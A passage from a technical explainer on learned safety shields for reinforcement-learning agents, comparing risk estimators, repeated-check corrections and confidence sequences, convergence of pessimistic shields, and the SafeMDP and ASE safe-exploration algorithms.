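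where n is the weight of the old interval, counted in visits. Suilen and colleagues start with n = 10 if the new data fit the old interval and n = 5 if they contradict it, so that contradictory data count for more.

The table below shows the risk a pessimistic shield would use, under each estimator, for an action that can end in Bad but hasn't done so yet. It uses δ = 0.05, a MAP prior of 10 for each of two outcomes, and Hoeffding's margin around the plain frequency. It also includes the Clopper-Pearson interval for comparison.

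| Clean visits | MAP | PAC (Hoeffding) | Clopper-Pearson | LUI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 23.7% | 30.4% | 16.8% | 20.0% |
| 100 | 7.6% | 13.6% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.9% | 4.3% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

MAP's estimates are on the safe side in this table only because the prior pulls them towards an even split, and the true risk is well below one half. If the true risk were above one half, the prior would make the action look safer than it is. Suilen and colleagues saw this kind of error in a betting game that the player wins 20 percent of the time. MAP was the only method they tested that produced a poor policy there, and it took almost 10,000 runs to recover. It also tended to overestimate how well its policies would perform.

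A less obvious weakness of LUI is that, with enough data, its interval becomes narrower than the random error it is supposed to cover. The interval's width shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while the random error in an observed frequency shrinks only as 1/√N. After 10,000 jumps with a true risk of 10 percent, the LUI interval is 0.1 percentage points wide, but the observed frequency typically differs from the true risk by about 0.3 points. The interval then contains the true risk only about 15 percent of the time.

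An error of 0.3 points rarely matters unless the risk is close to the limit. But a pessimistic shield built on LUI isn't pessimistic in the statistical sense, and Meggendorfer and colleagues rule out the method wherever a guarantee is required. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) also acknowledges that the intervals need not contain the true model, but argues that they are tighter in practice. However, it reports an initial weight of n = 0, which makes the update rule set both ends of the interval to the observed frequency, k/N.

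LUI lacks this guarantee but learns quickly. In every environment that Suilen and colleagues tested, it found an optimal policy before the other methods did. All three estimators converge to the true probabilities if the number of visits to every transition grows without limit, so the learner would eventually know the same things about a pair it keeps visiting, whichever estimator it used. The choice affects how far the shield can be trusted before then, and only PAC gives a guarantee after a finite number of visits.

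### Checking the same pair many times

Even the PAC guarantee holds only for a number of visits fixed in advance. In online learning, that number instead depends on the agent's choices, which depend on what happened to it earlier. In the toy example, a fall ends the episode and a landing allows another jump. If an agent jumps until it falls in one very long episode, the fall frequency it records averages 26 percent, although the true risk is 10 percent.

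The learner also computes its intervals repeatedly. An interval with a 5 percent chance of being wrong at each check has about a 19 percent chance of being wrong at least once in ten evenly spaced checks, even though the checks share most of their data. With unlimited checks, it is certain to be wrong eventually. Kueffner and colleagues prove this for a class of intervals that includes Hoeffding's and Clopper-Pearson's. If the error chance is small enough, there is a true probability for which such an interval has zero chance of being right at every count. The proof uses the law of the iterated logarithm, which implies that a running average differs from the true mean by more than any fixed multiple of 1/√N infinitely often.

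Such a failure is dangerous in a shield, because a pessimistic shield allows actions that are slightly too risky if their data happen to look good in at least one check.

Checking repeatedly without a correction probably does little harm in practice with Hoeffding's intervals. For a true risk of 10 percent and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's margin is about four and a half standard deviations of the observed frequency. A single check therefore errs far less than 5 percent of the time, which leaves room for many checks. Kueffner and colleagues, who point out the flaw in several published methods, could not find a case where the Hoeffding-based programs reliably failed. Clopper-Pearson intervals are much less conservative, and earlier work had already shown that, for some parameters, stopping once such an interval is narrow enough breaks the guarantee. A learner that switches to the tighter interval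 to save visits thus has more reason to correct for repeated checks.

The count rule for the support needs no correction for how often the learner recomputes the shield. The outcomes of a state-action pair behave like a list drawn up in advance, from which the agent reads the next entry at each visit. The agent decides when to read but can't influence the entries, so recomputing the shield doesn't affect whether the first 234 entries contain every possible next state. An interval computed only once, at a count chosen beforehand, needs no correction either, but it ignores all later data.

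To keep revising, a learner can divide its error chance among the checks as well as among the transitions. Ashok and colleagues halve the share each time, so the first check gets half of the total, the second a quarter, and so on. (Kueffner and colleagues found that the original program failed to do this properly.) The shares never add up to more than the total, but they shrink so fast that the width of the intervals may never shrink to zero. Hoeffding's margin always stays above 5.9 percentage points with 100 new visits between checks, and above 18.6 with 10. A pessimistic shield with a limit of 20 percent and 100 visits between checks would therefore block an action with a true risk of 15 percent in the long run.

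Kueffner and colleagues show that slower spending avoids this, for example giving check number i a share proportional to 1/i². After 100 checks and 10,000 visits, with δ = 0.05 for the transition, the margins are:

| Treatment of repeated checks | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4 |
| Shares proportional to 1/i² | 2.6 |
| Halving | 6.0 |

Halving does work if the gaps between checks also grow, for instance by doubling, but the shield then updates less and less often.

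Kueffner and colleagues recommend a confidence sequence instead, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with a probability of at least 1 − δ. One construction imagines a gambler for every candidate value q of the risk. The gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each outcome at odds that are fair if q is true. In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching 1/δ units is at most δ, however long the game lasts. The learner therefore discards q as soon as its gambler has that much. If the gambler starts out with no view about the risk, the upper end after N clean visits is

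1 − (δ / (N + 1))^(1/N)

With δ = 0.05, the upper bound is 7.3 percent after 100 clean visits, compared with 3.6 percent for the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is valid for only a single check. For a pair with one next state, the sum rule for the support needs 348 visits with this confidence sequence instead of 248.

In tests on a range of standard models, Kueffner and colleagues' best method needed on average 1.3 times as many samples as whichever method needed the fewest on each model. Their corrected version of Ashok and colleagues' method needed 50 times as many. The learners in these tests could enter bad states, so the figures measure statistical efficiency, not what a shielded agent would achieve.

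Hamel-De le Court and colleagues don't have this problem because they draw a set number of samples for each pair before building the shield, so ordinary Clopper-Pearson intervals are enough. Suilen and colleagues, whose learner computes policies, not shields, reuse the full error chance at every update. Their formula also divides the margin, rather than the error chance, by the number of transitions, which would make intervals narrower as the model grows. Brorholt and colleagues correctly divide the error chance, but only among transitions. With a total error chance of 0.1, their PAC intervals have a 90 percent guarantee for a single model fitted to counts fixed in advance, but not for the whole series of shields used while the agent learns.

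## When does a pessimistic shield converge, and which safe pairs does it never allow?

A count threshold sets how many times the agent must visit a pair, but the shield controls which pairs it may visit. With a limit of zero, a pessimistic shield equals the true shield if and only if the agent has enough data on every safe pair. In the simplest version of the online loop, the agent never gets that data.

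### The condition for equality

Suppose the limit is zero and the learner knows p_min but not the graph. Roderick and colleagues describe safety in this setting using closed sets of pairs. A set of pairs is closed if every state that its pairs can lead to has at least one pair in the set. An agent that starts in such a set can stay in it forever. Bad has no actions, so a closed set never contains a pair that can lead to Bad. The true shield allows exactly the pairs in the largest closed set, which the deletion procedure for the safe region also finds.

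The learner can look for closed sets only among pairs whose next states it knows. These are the known pairs and the seed, provided the designer supplies the next states of the seed pairs too. Call this collection K. Then

true shield T = the largest closed set of pairs

learned shield L = the largest closed set of pairs within K

The two shields are equal exactly when K contains every pair in T. The proof assumes that the learner's counts have not missed a possible next state. A suitable threshold makes this assumption as likely to hold as the designer wants.

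1. L contains no unsafe pair. It is a closed set, and T, the largest closed set, contains all the others.
2. If K contains all of T, then T is a closed set within K. L is the largest such set, so it contains T, and by step 1 it contains nothing else.
3. If K lacks some pair of T, then L lacks it too, and the shields differ.

The proof needs no data on unsafe pairs. In the toy example, T consists of five pairs: waiting at Home, going east, going north, going west and waiting in Room. With a threshold of 44 visits, visiting each of these pairs 44 times (220 visits in total) is enough to make the learned shield equal to the true one, and none of those visits has to be a jump.

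This saving in data is smaller when the limit is above zero. Suppose an action lands the agent on a slippery roof 10 percent of the time, and every action on the roof ends in Bad half the time. The first action's risk is 5 percent, so a limit of 8 percent allows it. A pessimistic shield without data on the roof treats the roof as always leading to Bad, so it estimates the action's risk at 10 percent or more and blocks it. To allow the action, the learner needs data on the roof actions, whose own risk of 50 percent is far above the limit.

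The guarantee that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove for their budget shield has stricter requirements. It depends on the learned model's worst error on any pair, safe or not, so it improves only if the data cover every pair. It also requires some slack, meaning that the lowest risk the learner can prove from the start must be strictly below the limit. Coverage is not an obstacle in their setting, because their simulator can supply samples of any pair on request.

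### Agreement on the states a safe agent can reach

Most agents don't need the learned shield to equal the true shield in every state. A safe pair is reachable if the agent can get from the start to its state by taking only safe pairs. The reachable safe pairs form a closed set, because any state they lead to can also be reached through safe pairs, and the true shield allows at least one action there.

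The same proof works with the reachable safe pairs in place of T. If K contains all of them, they form a closed subset of K, so the learned shield allows them all. If K is missing one, the learned shield blocks a safe action in a state that a safe agent can reach. So the two shields agree on all reachable states exactly when K contains every reachable safe pair.

This makes no difference in the toy example, because all five safe pairs are reachable. In the variant with the ledge, waiting on the ledge is safe but not reachable, so the learned shield can block it forever and still satisfy this kind of agreement.

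### Does the shield only become more permissive?

With a limit of zero, the pessimistic shield never withdraws a pair it has allowed, as long as the counts include every possible successor of each known pair. Visits only add pairs to K, the set of known pairs, and enlarging K can't shrink its largest closed subset. But if a known pair leads to a new state on its hundredth visit, the learner has to add that state to the pair's support and may have to withdraw the pair.

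With a positive limit, a pessimistic shield built from fresh intervals can become stricter through bad luck alone. Suppose the limit is 20 percent and the learner has recorded 200 jumps, 20 of which ended in Bad. With Hoeffding's margin and δ = 0.05, the upper bound on the risk is 19.6 percent, so the shield allows jump. The agent then jumps ten more times and ends in Bad three times, which happens about 6 percent of the time when the true risk is 10 percent. The upper bound rises to 20.3 percent, and the shield blocks jump again.

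The block may be permanent. Once the shield blocks jump, no further jumps take place, so no new data can correct the unlucky estimate and the shield stays different from the true one. The intervals that Suilen and colleagues use can have the same problem, because a new interval may extend beyond the old one. This is useful if the environment changes but a drawback otherwise.

Intersecting each new interval with all the earlier ones fixes this. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) does so for a simulated rover that explores unknown terrain, so the set of states it classifies as safe never shrinks. With intersection, each new set of possible models lies inside the old one, so its worst model can be no worse than before. The upper bound on each pair's risk therefore never rises, and a pair that passes the test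 once keeps passing it. In the example, the upper bound for jump would stay at 19.6 percent.

Intersecting the intervals also makes errors permanent, because once one interval misses the true value, every later intersection misses it too. So the method is sound only if, with high probability, all the intervals contain the true value, as in a confidence sequence.

### How often the agent has to visit

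K eventually contains every reachable safe pair if the agent would visit each of them infinitely often in an endless run of learning. Each pair then reaches the threshold after finitely many episodes, and once they all have, the two shields agree on reachable states. With a positive risk limit, the threshold has no fixed value, but continued visits still shrink the intervals until every pair whose risk is strictly below the limit is allowed.

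Resets make endless visits possible, because each episode gives the agent a new chance. Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on be the probabilities that the agent visits a given pair in the first, second and third episode, each calculated from everything that happened in the episodes before. The dependence on the past is unavoidable here, since each episode changes the agent's policy and sometimes the shield. The extended Borel–Cantelli lemma, which *Small steps no more* (2025) quotes for a proof about a simpler learning problem, covers this case. With probability one, the agent visits the pair in infinitely many episodes exactly when

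p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … = ∞

A constant probability per episode and one that falls as 1/k in episode k both satisfy the condition. *On the convergence of projective-simulation-based reinforcement learning in Markov decision processes* (2019) uses this to let an agent explore less over time while still trying everything infinitely often. Its argument requires a communicating environment, in which the agent can get from any non-terminal state to any other. An agent that always restarts at Home needs only a route from Home to each pair.

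A decreasing exploration rate can still fail for pairs that require several exploratory moves to visit. Suppose the agent makes an exploratory move with probability 1/k in episode k, and visiting a pair requires two such moves in a row. The probability of a visit in episode k is then about 1/k², so the agent visits the pair only about 1.64 times on average, even over infinitely many episodes. A rate that falls as 1/√k would be slow enough for this pair, but not for one that requires three exploratory moves.

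Even when the condition holds, visits can accumulate very slowly. If the probability of a visit in episode k is 1/k, the expected number of visits after K episodes is roughly the natural logarithm of K, so reaching an expected 44 visits takes about 7 × 10¹⁸ episodes. With a constant probability of 5 percent, it takes about 880.

### One unbroken run

Without resets, the agent can never visit some pairs often enough. In the toy example, an agent that goes north ends up in Room and stays there. It can take that action at most once, so the pair can't reach any threshold above one. The same is true whenever an action leads somewhere the agent can't return from. If the agent might return but isn't certain to, the number of visits is still finite and may be below the threshold.

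Entering Room also ends learning about the rest of the environment. If the agent goes north on its first move, it eventually learns that waiting in Room is safe. The learned and true shields then agree on every action the agent can still take, although the agent has not learned what lies to the east.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that most guarantees for exploration algorithms assume ergodicity, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other by some policy. They paraphrase this as every mistake eventually being forgiven, and give a crashed model helicopter as a counterexample. They define safety as being able to return home with at least a chosen probability whenever someone calls the agent back.

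A learner on one unbroken run also can't always tell whether a state is unreachable or just not reached yet. A proof in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) compares environments that differ in the probability ε of crossing from one state to another. Until the learner has visited the second state, its history looks the same for every value of ε, including zero, when crossing is impossible.

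Suilen and colleagues avoid getting stuck in dead ends by starting a new run as soon as the agent enters a state from which reaching the target is already certain or impossible. Their program can identify these states because they know the graph.

### Why the strict loop stalls

All these conditions depend on visits, which a shield can prevent. If the shield blocks a pair in every episode, the probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ are all zero, and so is their sum.

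Suppose that a visit to a pair tells the learner only about that pair, and that the agent takes only certified pairs. Suppose also that the seed gives the agent at least one certified pair at the start. Then the learned shield never grows beyond the seed. The proof is by induction:

1. Before any data arrive, K is the seed, and the learned shield is the largest closed set within the seed. Call it L₀.
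2. As long as the shield is L₀, the agent takes only pairs from L₀, all of which belong to the seed.
3. Visits to seed pairs add nothing to K, because K already contains them. So K is still the seed, and the next shield is L₀ again.

The argument does not depend on the number of visits, the threshold, the exploration rate or resets. The table shows results from the toy example with different seeds.

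| Seed | Pairs the shield allows, at first and forever | Safe pairs it blocks forever |
|---|---|---|
| Wait at Home | Wait at Home | East, west, north, wait in Room |
| Wait at Home, east | Wait at Home | East, west, north, wait in Room |
| Wait at Home, east, west | All three | North, wait in Room |
| All five safe pairs | All five | None |

In the second row, the shield blocks east even though the designer has said it is safe, because going east takes the agent to Corridor, where the learner knows of no safe action. East stays blocked until the learner knows that west is safe in Corridor. The agent can try west only in Corridor, which it can reach only by going east, so waiting at Home never unblocks east. The designer can unblock it by adding west to the seed.

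So the strict loop reaches the true shield on reachable states only if the seed already contains every reachable safe pair, which leaves nothing to learn. Avoiding this requires dropping one of the two assumptions. Moldovan and Abbeel drop the first by letting the agent learn about pairs before visiting them, which they call critical for safety. Roderick and colleagues also drop it, by assuming that the learner knows which pairs behave alike. They warn that otherwise the safe set might stop growing and leave the agent with a poor policy forever. Dropping the second means letting the agent take pairs without a certificate, at some risk.

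### When the learner already has the graph

If the limit is zero and the graph is known, the learner has nothing left to learn, because the graph in effect provides a seed that contains every perfectly safe pair.

If the limit is positive, the learner still has to estimate probabilities, and the worst case for an untried pair is easy to work out. The pessimistic shield may put almost all the probability on whichever possible next state is the most dangerous. Up to a negligible amount,

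worst-case risk of an untried pair = the highest worst-case risk among its possible next states

The shield therefore allows an untried pair only if each of its possible outcomes would be acceptable even if it were certain to happen. Jump fails this test under any limit below 100 percent, because Bad is one of its possible outcomes.

The strict loop therefore stalls here too. Suppose the shield looks ahead without a time limit and the agent starts in the safe region. Before any data arrive, the worst-case model makes reaching Bad almost certain from any state outside the region, because every policy there has some path to Bad. The shield thus allows exactly the pairs that keep the agent in the safe region. The agent takes only those pairs, so its data improve the estimates only for pairs that were already perfectly safe. The shield remains the classical one, whether the designer accepts a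 risk of 1 percent or 50 percent.

In the toy example, under a limit of 20 percent, the true shield allows all six pairs, while the pessimistic shield allows five and never allows the sixth. The loss is much larger in an environment where most useful actions carry a small, acceptable risk, because the strict loop blocks all of those risky actions forever.

Data from elsewhere can help more when the learner knows the graph, because it can combine the two. Suppose jump were the only action in Corridor. Records of 185 jumps, with one in ten ending badly, would then unblock east as well as jump, even if nobody had ever gone east. The learner would know from the graph that east always leads to Corridor, and from the records that the risk from there is acceptable.

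A shield built on smoothed point estimates isn't pessimistic in this sense, and it can allow an untried pair simply because the pair has many possible next states. In the formula that Brorholt and colleagues use, any prior weight above 1 gives an untried pair with k possible next states an estimate of 1/k for each. If one of those states is Bad and the others are harmless, the estimated risk is 50 percent for a pair with two next states and 20 percent for a pair with five. Under a limit of 20 percent, the shield blocks the first pair and allows the second, although the learner has no evidence about either.

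### Safe pairs that never get a certificate

A safe pair can remain blocked for several reasons, with different consequences. In the table, "safe" means that the true shield allows the pair.

| Why the pair stays blocked | Example | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Only an unsafe pair leads to it | Waiting on the ledge, limit of zero | Nothing, unless the designer moves the starting state |
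| It lies behind a safe pair that has no certificate | West, while the shield blocks east | Any reward beyond the blocked pair |
| It is a one-way door, and there are no resets | North | Any extra reward available in Room |
| Its risk equals the limit | Jump, limit of 10 percent | Whatever jumping would earn |
| The learner can't confirm its support | Any pair outside the seed, with a limit of zero and neither the graph nor p_min | All reward beyond the seed |
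| Its risk is acceptable, but the agent never tries it | Jump, limit of 20 percent, known graph | Whatever jumping would earn |

A loss listed in the last column lowers the agent's reward only if the current task rewards what was lost. If the agent earns one point for each step it spends in Room, it can earn 99 points in a 100-step episode under the true shield and none under the stalled one.

One-way doors are the hardest case to judge, because blocking them can be the right decision. Roderick and colleagues call a place like Room a safe island. A true safe island has no safe way back, while a false one has a way back that is safe but that the agent hasn't established as safe. Suppose Room had a harmless exit to Home that the agent had never tried. If the agent entered Room in an unbroken run, waiting would be its only certified action, so it would stay there forever and never reach the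 better rewards a few steps away.

Moldovan and Abbeel give a sharper version. The agent considers two environments equally likely, and the way back from a certain state goes through a different state in each. The agent can be sure that a way back exists, but no single route is certain to work, so they conclude that entering that state is unsafe.

For this reason, Roderick and colleagues certify a pair only together with a safe route back to the pairs already certified. Their program starts from all the pairs whose next states it has settled. It discards the pairs the agent can't reach from the current safe set, then those from which the agent can't return, then those that might lead outside the remaining pairs, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. Turchetta and colleagues also require that the agent can reach a state safely and return from it safely.

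Both therefore aim at a smaller target than the true shield, one that excludes north by definition. Their learners can converge completely to that target, but we can't conclude anything about Room from this. Roderick and colleagues accept the loss because telling true islands from false ones would require the learner to examine every possible route out of every island. In an environment with resets, the restriction is unnecessary because the agent returns from Room when the episode ends.

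The effect of a risk exactly at the limit depends partly on whether the designer uses a strict test. Brorholt and colleagues allow an action if its probability of staying safe is at least 1 − θ, where θ is the risk limit. With θ at 10 percent, the true shield allows jump, whose risk is exactly 10 percent. After a million jumps with one in ten ending badly, the upper bound on the risk is still about 10.1 percent, so the pessimistic shield still blocks jump. Galesloot and colleagues require the probability of staying safe to be strictly greater than 1 − θ. If the designer also applies this test to the true model, the true shield blocks jump too, and the pessimistic shield agrees with it from the start. The optimistic shield then fails to converge, because the lower bound on the risk stays below 10 percent.

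A designer who wants to allow jump can raise the limit a little. At 11 percent, the pessimistic shield would allow it after about 18,400 jumps. A designer whose limit is zero doesn't have that option, so the learner depends on p_min or the graph. Without either, no amount of data about a pair can certify it, just as no amount can certify a pair whose risk equals a positive limit.

### When no action has a certificate

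A shield that blocks every action leaves the agent with no action to take, so the shield needs a rule for that case. The strictest rule is not to run the agent at all. Galesloot and colleagues assume in their proofs that every state has an action the shield allows, and say that otherwise no shield exists. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can't build their shield when they have too few samples.

In practice, Galesloot and colleagues and Brorholt and colleagues fall back on the action with the lowest worst-case risk and any others within a small margin of it, for example 1 percentage point. Jansen and colleagues need no separate rule, because their test compares each action with the safest one available, and the safest one always passes. They prove that their shield leaves the agent without an action only if none was available before shielding.

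These rules prevent deadlock and also let the learner collect data. Before any data arrive, a pessimistic learner without a seed or a graph rates every action as certain to lead to disaster. All actions therefore tie for safest, and the fallback rule allows them all. In the experiments of Brorholt and colleagues, whose learner has the graph but no probabilities, the pessimistic shield relied mostly on its fallback rule until the first update after 1,000 episodes.

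One version of the toy example has a limit of zero, a threshold of 44 visits, no seed and an agent that chooses at random among the allowed actions. If the episodes are long, the agent waits at Home, goes east and goes north about 950 times each in the first 1,000 episodes. It goes west about 480 times and has plenty of time to wait in Room. At the first update, all five safe pairs are known and the learned shield equals the true one. By then the agent has also jumped about 480 times and ended up in Bad about 48 times.

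A seed containing only waiting at Home would have prevented all of those falls, but also all of the learning, because the learner does not need the fallback rule in a state with a certified action. A learner that starts with a little safe knowledge can therefore end up with a much less permissive shield than a learner that starts with none.

The timing of updates matters for the same reason. Suppose the learner recomputes the shield after every step instead. The fallback at Home then ends as soon as one action there gets a certificate, and the counts for the other actions stop rising, perhaps one visit short of the threshold. If waiting is certified first, the agent waits at Home forever. If going north is certified first, the agent has to go north at the start of every episode and never sees Corridor again. Brorholt and colleagues observed a similar effect when they kept all exploration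 inside the shield. Once the shield had found one acceptable route, the agent eventually stopped trying new actions.

A shield with a fallback rule can become less permissive as it gets more data, even if the learner intersects its intervals. Suppose the limit is 20 percent and the worst-case risks of two actions are 25 and 25.5 percent. Both exceed the limit, so the fallback applies, and with a margin of 1 point it allows both actions. When more data lower the first action's worst-case risk to 19 percent, that action passes the test, the fallback no longer applies, and the shield stops allowing the second action.

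A fallback rule based on worst-case risk also favours actions the agent has tried often over safer ones. Suppose the graph is unknown, the limit is 20 percent, waiting at Home is in the seed, and every episode starts in Corridor. At first jump and west are tied, so the agent may take either. By the first update it has jumped 20 times, with two falls, and gone west five times without incident. With Hoeffding's margin, the worst-case risk is 40 percent for jump and 61 percent for west. Both exceed the 20 percent limit, so the fallback applies and allows only jump.

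The agent then keeps jumping, the upper bound for jump keeps falling, and after about 185 jumps, jump passes the test on its own. West is perfectly safe, but its upper bound stays at 61 percent because the agent never goes west again. Brorholt and colleagues saw a similar effect in a simulated aircraft that has to avoid another plane. The agent found an imperfect route early on, and the route looked safer than the alternatives because the agent had flown it more often. The shield then restricted the agent to that route, even though a safer one might have existed.

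Other fallback rules allow less data to be collected. In the offline method of Galesloot and colleagues, the new policy copies an existing baseline policy wherever the dataset contains too few examples of a pair, with a cut-off of three or seven depending on the task. The shield also applies to the baseline, and it divides the probability of each blocked action equally among the allowed ones. Collecting a second dataset with the new policy would therefore add no visits to blocked pairs, whereas an unshielded baseline would keep sampling rare pairs at its usual rate.

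## How can evidence from safe actions certify untried ones?

A pessimistic shield stops expanding if the learner gets information only about the state-action pairs the agent has tried. Expanding the shield without taking risks requires an assumption that links pairs, so that the learner can use evidence from tried pairs to draw conclusions about untried ones.

In the toy example with a limit of zero, suppose the seed contains waiting at Home, going east and going west. The designer also states that north works like east, except that it leads to Room instead of Corridor, and that waiting in Room works like waiting at Home. From the fact that east always leads to Corridor, the learner can infer that north always leads to Room and that the agent can wait there safely. The learned shield therefore allows all five safe pairs, although the agent has never gone north. Its safety depends on the designer's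 claim being true, because the shield would still allow north if north sometimes led to Bad.

### How far the shield can grow

The link determines in advance how far the shield can grow. Begin with the seed, and suppose the learner knows everything that visits to it could reveal. Then add each state that passes three tests:

1. The link, applied to what the learner knows about the current set, shows that the state is safe.
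2. The agent can reach the state from the current set in one step.
3. The agent can return from the state to the current set through states that pass the first test.

This process repeats with the enlarged set until a round adds nothing. The result is the expansion closure of the seed, which contains everything a learner can certify with that link without ever taking an uncertified action. The closure can be much smaller than the set the true shield allows. More data can't enlarge it, because the definition already assumes the learner has perfect knowledge of every state in the set. If episodes end in a reset, the designer can drop the third test.

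### Smooth safety values

Turchetta and colleagues gave the closure a precise form for their algorithm, SafeMDP. Each action has a single outcome, which the agent knows in advance, but the agent doesn't know which states are bad. A learned shield usually starts instead with a list of bad states and unknown transitions. In SafeMDP, each state s has an unknown safety value r(s) and is safe if r(s) is at least a threshold h. The agent can take noisy measurements of this value only in states it visits. If some actions are dangerous in themselves, such as driving up a steep slope, the designer adds a state for each action, with its own safety value.

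The link is smoothness. The designer supplies a distance d between states and a number L, called a Lipschitz constant, such that the safety value changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the learner knows the values in a set S to within a tolerance ε, the three tests become three operators:

safe(S) = S, plus every state s with r(s′) − ε − L·d(s, s′) > h for some s′ in S

reach(S) = S, plus every state one action away from S

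return(S) = every state from which some path through safe(S) leads back to S

The next set consists of the states that belong to all three. Repeating this from the seed gives the closure at tolerance ε.

An example with six positions in a line shows where the expansion stops. The agent can stay or move one step left or right. The threshold is 0, the seed is position 0, and L is 1 per step.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
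|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True safety value | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

All six positions are safe. With a tolerance of zero, the first three rounds add positions 1, 2 and 3, one per round because of the reachability test. The best guarantee for position 4 comes from position 3 and is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, which is below the threshold. Positions 4 and 5 therefore stay blocked forever, although both have a higher safety value than position 3.

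No other learner with the same link could do better. The measurements at positions 0 to 3 and the smoothness assumption also allow a line where position 4 has a value of −0.1, and certifying position 4 would be a mistake on that line.

A designer who knew that neighbouring values in the table never differ by more than 0.8 could solve the problem by setting L to 0.8. The value at position 3 would then imply a value of at least 0.1 at position 4, and the expansion would reach the end of the line. Setting L too high makes the shield less permissive, which more data cannot fix, and setting it too low removes the safety guarantee.

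### What SafeMDP proves

SafeMDP estimates the safety values with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that uses measurements at some points to give an estimate and a margin of error at every other point. Each round has four steps:

1. The learner computes an interval for each state's safety value, intersects it with all earlier intervals, and applies the three tests using the lower ends.
2. It lists the expanders. These are certified states where a measurement as high as the upper end of the interval would certify something new.
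3. The agent travels to the expander with the widest interval, by the shortest safe route, and takes a measurement.
4. The learner updates the Gaussian process. It stops when no expander has an interval wider than ε.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state and that after finitely many measurements

closure at ε ⊆ certified set ⊆ closure at 0

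On the line with a tolerance of 0.5, the value at position 2 guarantees only 1.4 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.1 at position 3, so the closure at 0.5 ends at position 2. The theorem then allows the certified set to end at either position 2 or position 3. With any tolerance below 0.4, both closures end at position 3, so the certified set must too. Greater accuracy can therefore add position 3 but not position 4. SafeMDP converges to the closure of its seed, which equals the true safe region only if the smoothness assumption is enough to extend the closure to every safe state.

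The number of measurements needed is at most the smallest t for which

t / (β_t · g_t) ≥ C · N / ε²

Here N is the number of states in the closure at 0, C depends on the measurement noise, and g_t is the most information that t measurements could give about the safety values. The intervals extend √β_t standard deviations to either side of the estimate, where β_t = 2B + 300 · g_t · log³(t/δ) and B bounds how irregular the safety values can be. Halving the tolerance multiplies the bound by at least four. The bound is also larger when safety values can change quickly from state to state, because this increases g_t.

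In the main experiment, a simulated rover explored 120 by 70 metres of real Martian terrain in one-metre squares. It could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and the designers set the threshold at 25. The area contained a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. In 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored more than 80 percent of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe action. Each of the alternatives did worse:

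- Without the return test, the rover soon got stuck.
- Without the safety test, it crossed the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe action.
- Without the search for expanders, it stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.
- With random exploration, it attempted an unsafe action after a while.

The theorem doesn't cover this run. Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2, which makes the intervals about 1.4 standard deviations wide on each side. With δ = 0.05, the theorem's formula would require at least 488 standard deviations by round 525, even if g_t were only 1. They also certified states directly from the Gaussian process and used L only to find expanders. The result is evidence that the method can work with much narrower intervals than the proof requires, on terrain where a five-degree buffer absorbs some of the errors.

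### Analogies between pairs

Roderick and colleagues dropped the assumption that the transitions are known and deterministic. In their setting, the designer says which state-action pairs are immediately dangerous, and the learner has to discover where the other pairs lead. Their example is a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet off the ground. If each movement has the same effect on a high rope, the walker can learn from practice what would happen there.

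Their algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), expresses the link between two pairs in two parts. A mapping α matches each next state of one pair with a counterpart for the other, such as the same position on the other rope. A distance Δ then limits how much the matched probabilities can differ:

Σ |P(s′ | s, a) − P(α(s′) | s̃, ã)| ≤ Δ

The sum runs over all states s′. For the two ropes, Δ is zero.

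ASE keeps a margin of error for the transition probabilities of each state-action pair. If the margin for a practice pair is w, the margin for its analogue is at most w + Δ, where Δ is the distance between the two pairs. Once a pair's margin falls below p_min/2, ASE considers its next states settled. It certifies the pair if it also finds a route back to the certified set on which every pair is settled. The theory assumes that the necessary pairs have analogues within a distance of p_min/4, which leaves another p_min/4 for the error in the data.

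With a limit of zero, this is stricter than necessary. If a next state were possible for one pair and its counterpart impossible for the other, that difference alone would add at least p_min to the sum. Any two pairs less than p_min apart must therefore have matching supports, so a learner could use the count rule to determine the practice pair's support and then copy it to the other pair. In the earlier example with 400 pairs, the count rule takes 234 visits. If that environment has 100 states, reducing the margin to p_min/4 with the formula used in ASE takes about 1.2 million visits. ASE needs estimates of the probabilities anyway, because it also aims for a near-optimal reward.

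### The search for useful practice

ASE practises only what it needs to check a planned route. It first plans the most rewarding route that the data don't rule out. If every pair on the route has a certificate, the agent follows the route. Otherwise, ASE starts from the first uncertified pairs on the route and searches outwards, one step at a time, for possible ways back. When it finds a pair whose next states are still unsettled, it sends the agent to practise on an analogue inside the certified set. If no practice could help, it labels the uncertified pairs unsafe and plans a different route.

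Roderick and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the agent never takes a dangerous pair and that it acts near-optimally on all but a limited number of steps. Near-optimal means that the expected future reward is within ε of what the best safe policy would earn. The learner stops updating a pair's counts after m visits, where m is of the order of

|S|/ε̃² + ln(|S||A|/ε̃)/ε̃²

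with ε̃ = min(p_min, ε(1 − γ)², 1/H²)

and the number of steps that fall short is at most of the order of

H · m · |S||A| · ln(1/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))

|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and γ is the discount factor, by which a reward loses value for each step of delay. H is a time horizon that grows with the discount factor and with the time the agent needs to travel between certified states. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, ε̃ is at most 0.00001, so 1/ε̃² is at least 10 billion. Roderick and colleagues say that they didn't intend the bound to be tight and that it doesn't reflect the savings from guided exploration.

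ASE's guarantee covers reward, not permissiveness. ASE expands the certified set only towards promising routes, so many safe state-action pairs may stay blocked after the agent has learned to act near-optimally. If the designer later moved the reward, the learner would have to start expanding the set again.

### What each assumption does

The proof for ASE rests on several assumptions, each of which prevents a different failure.

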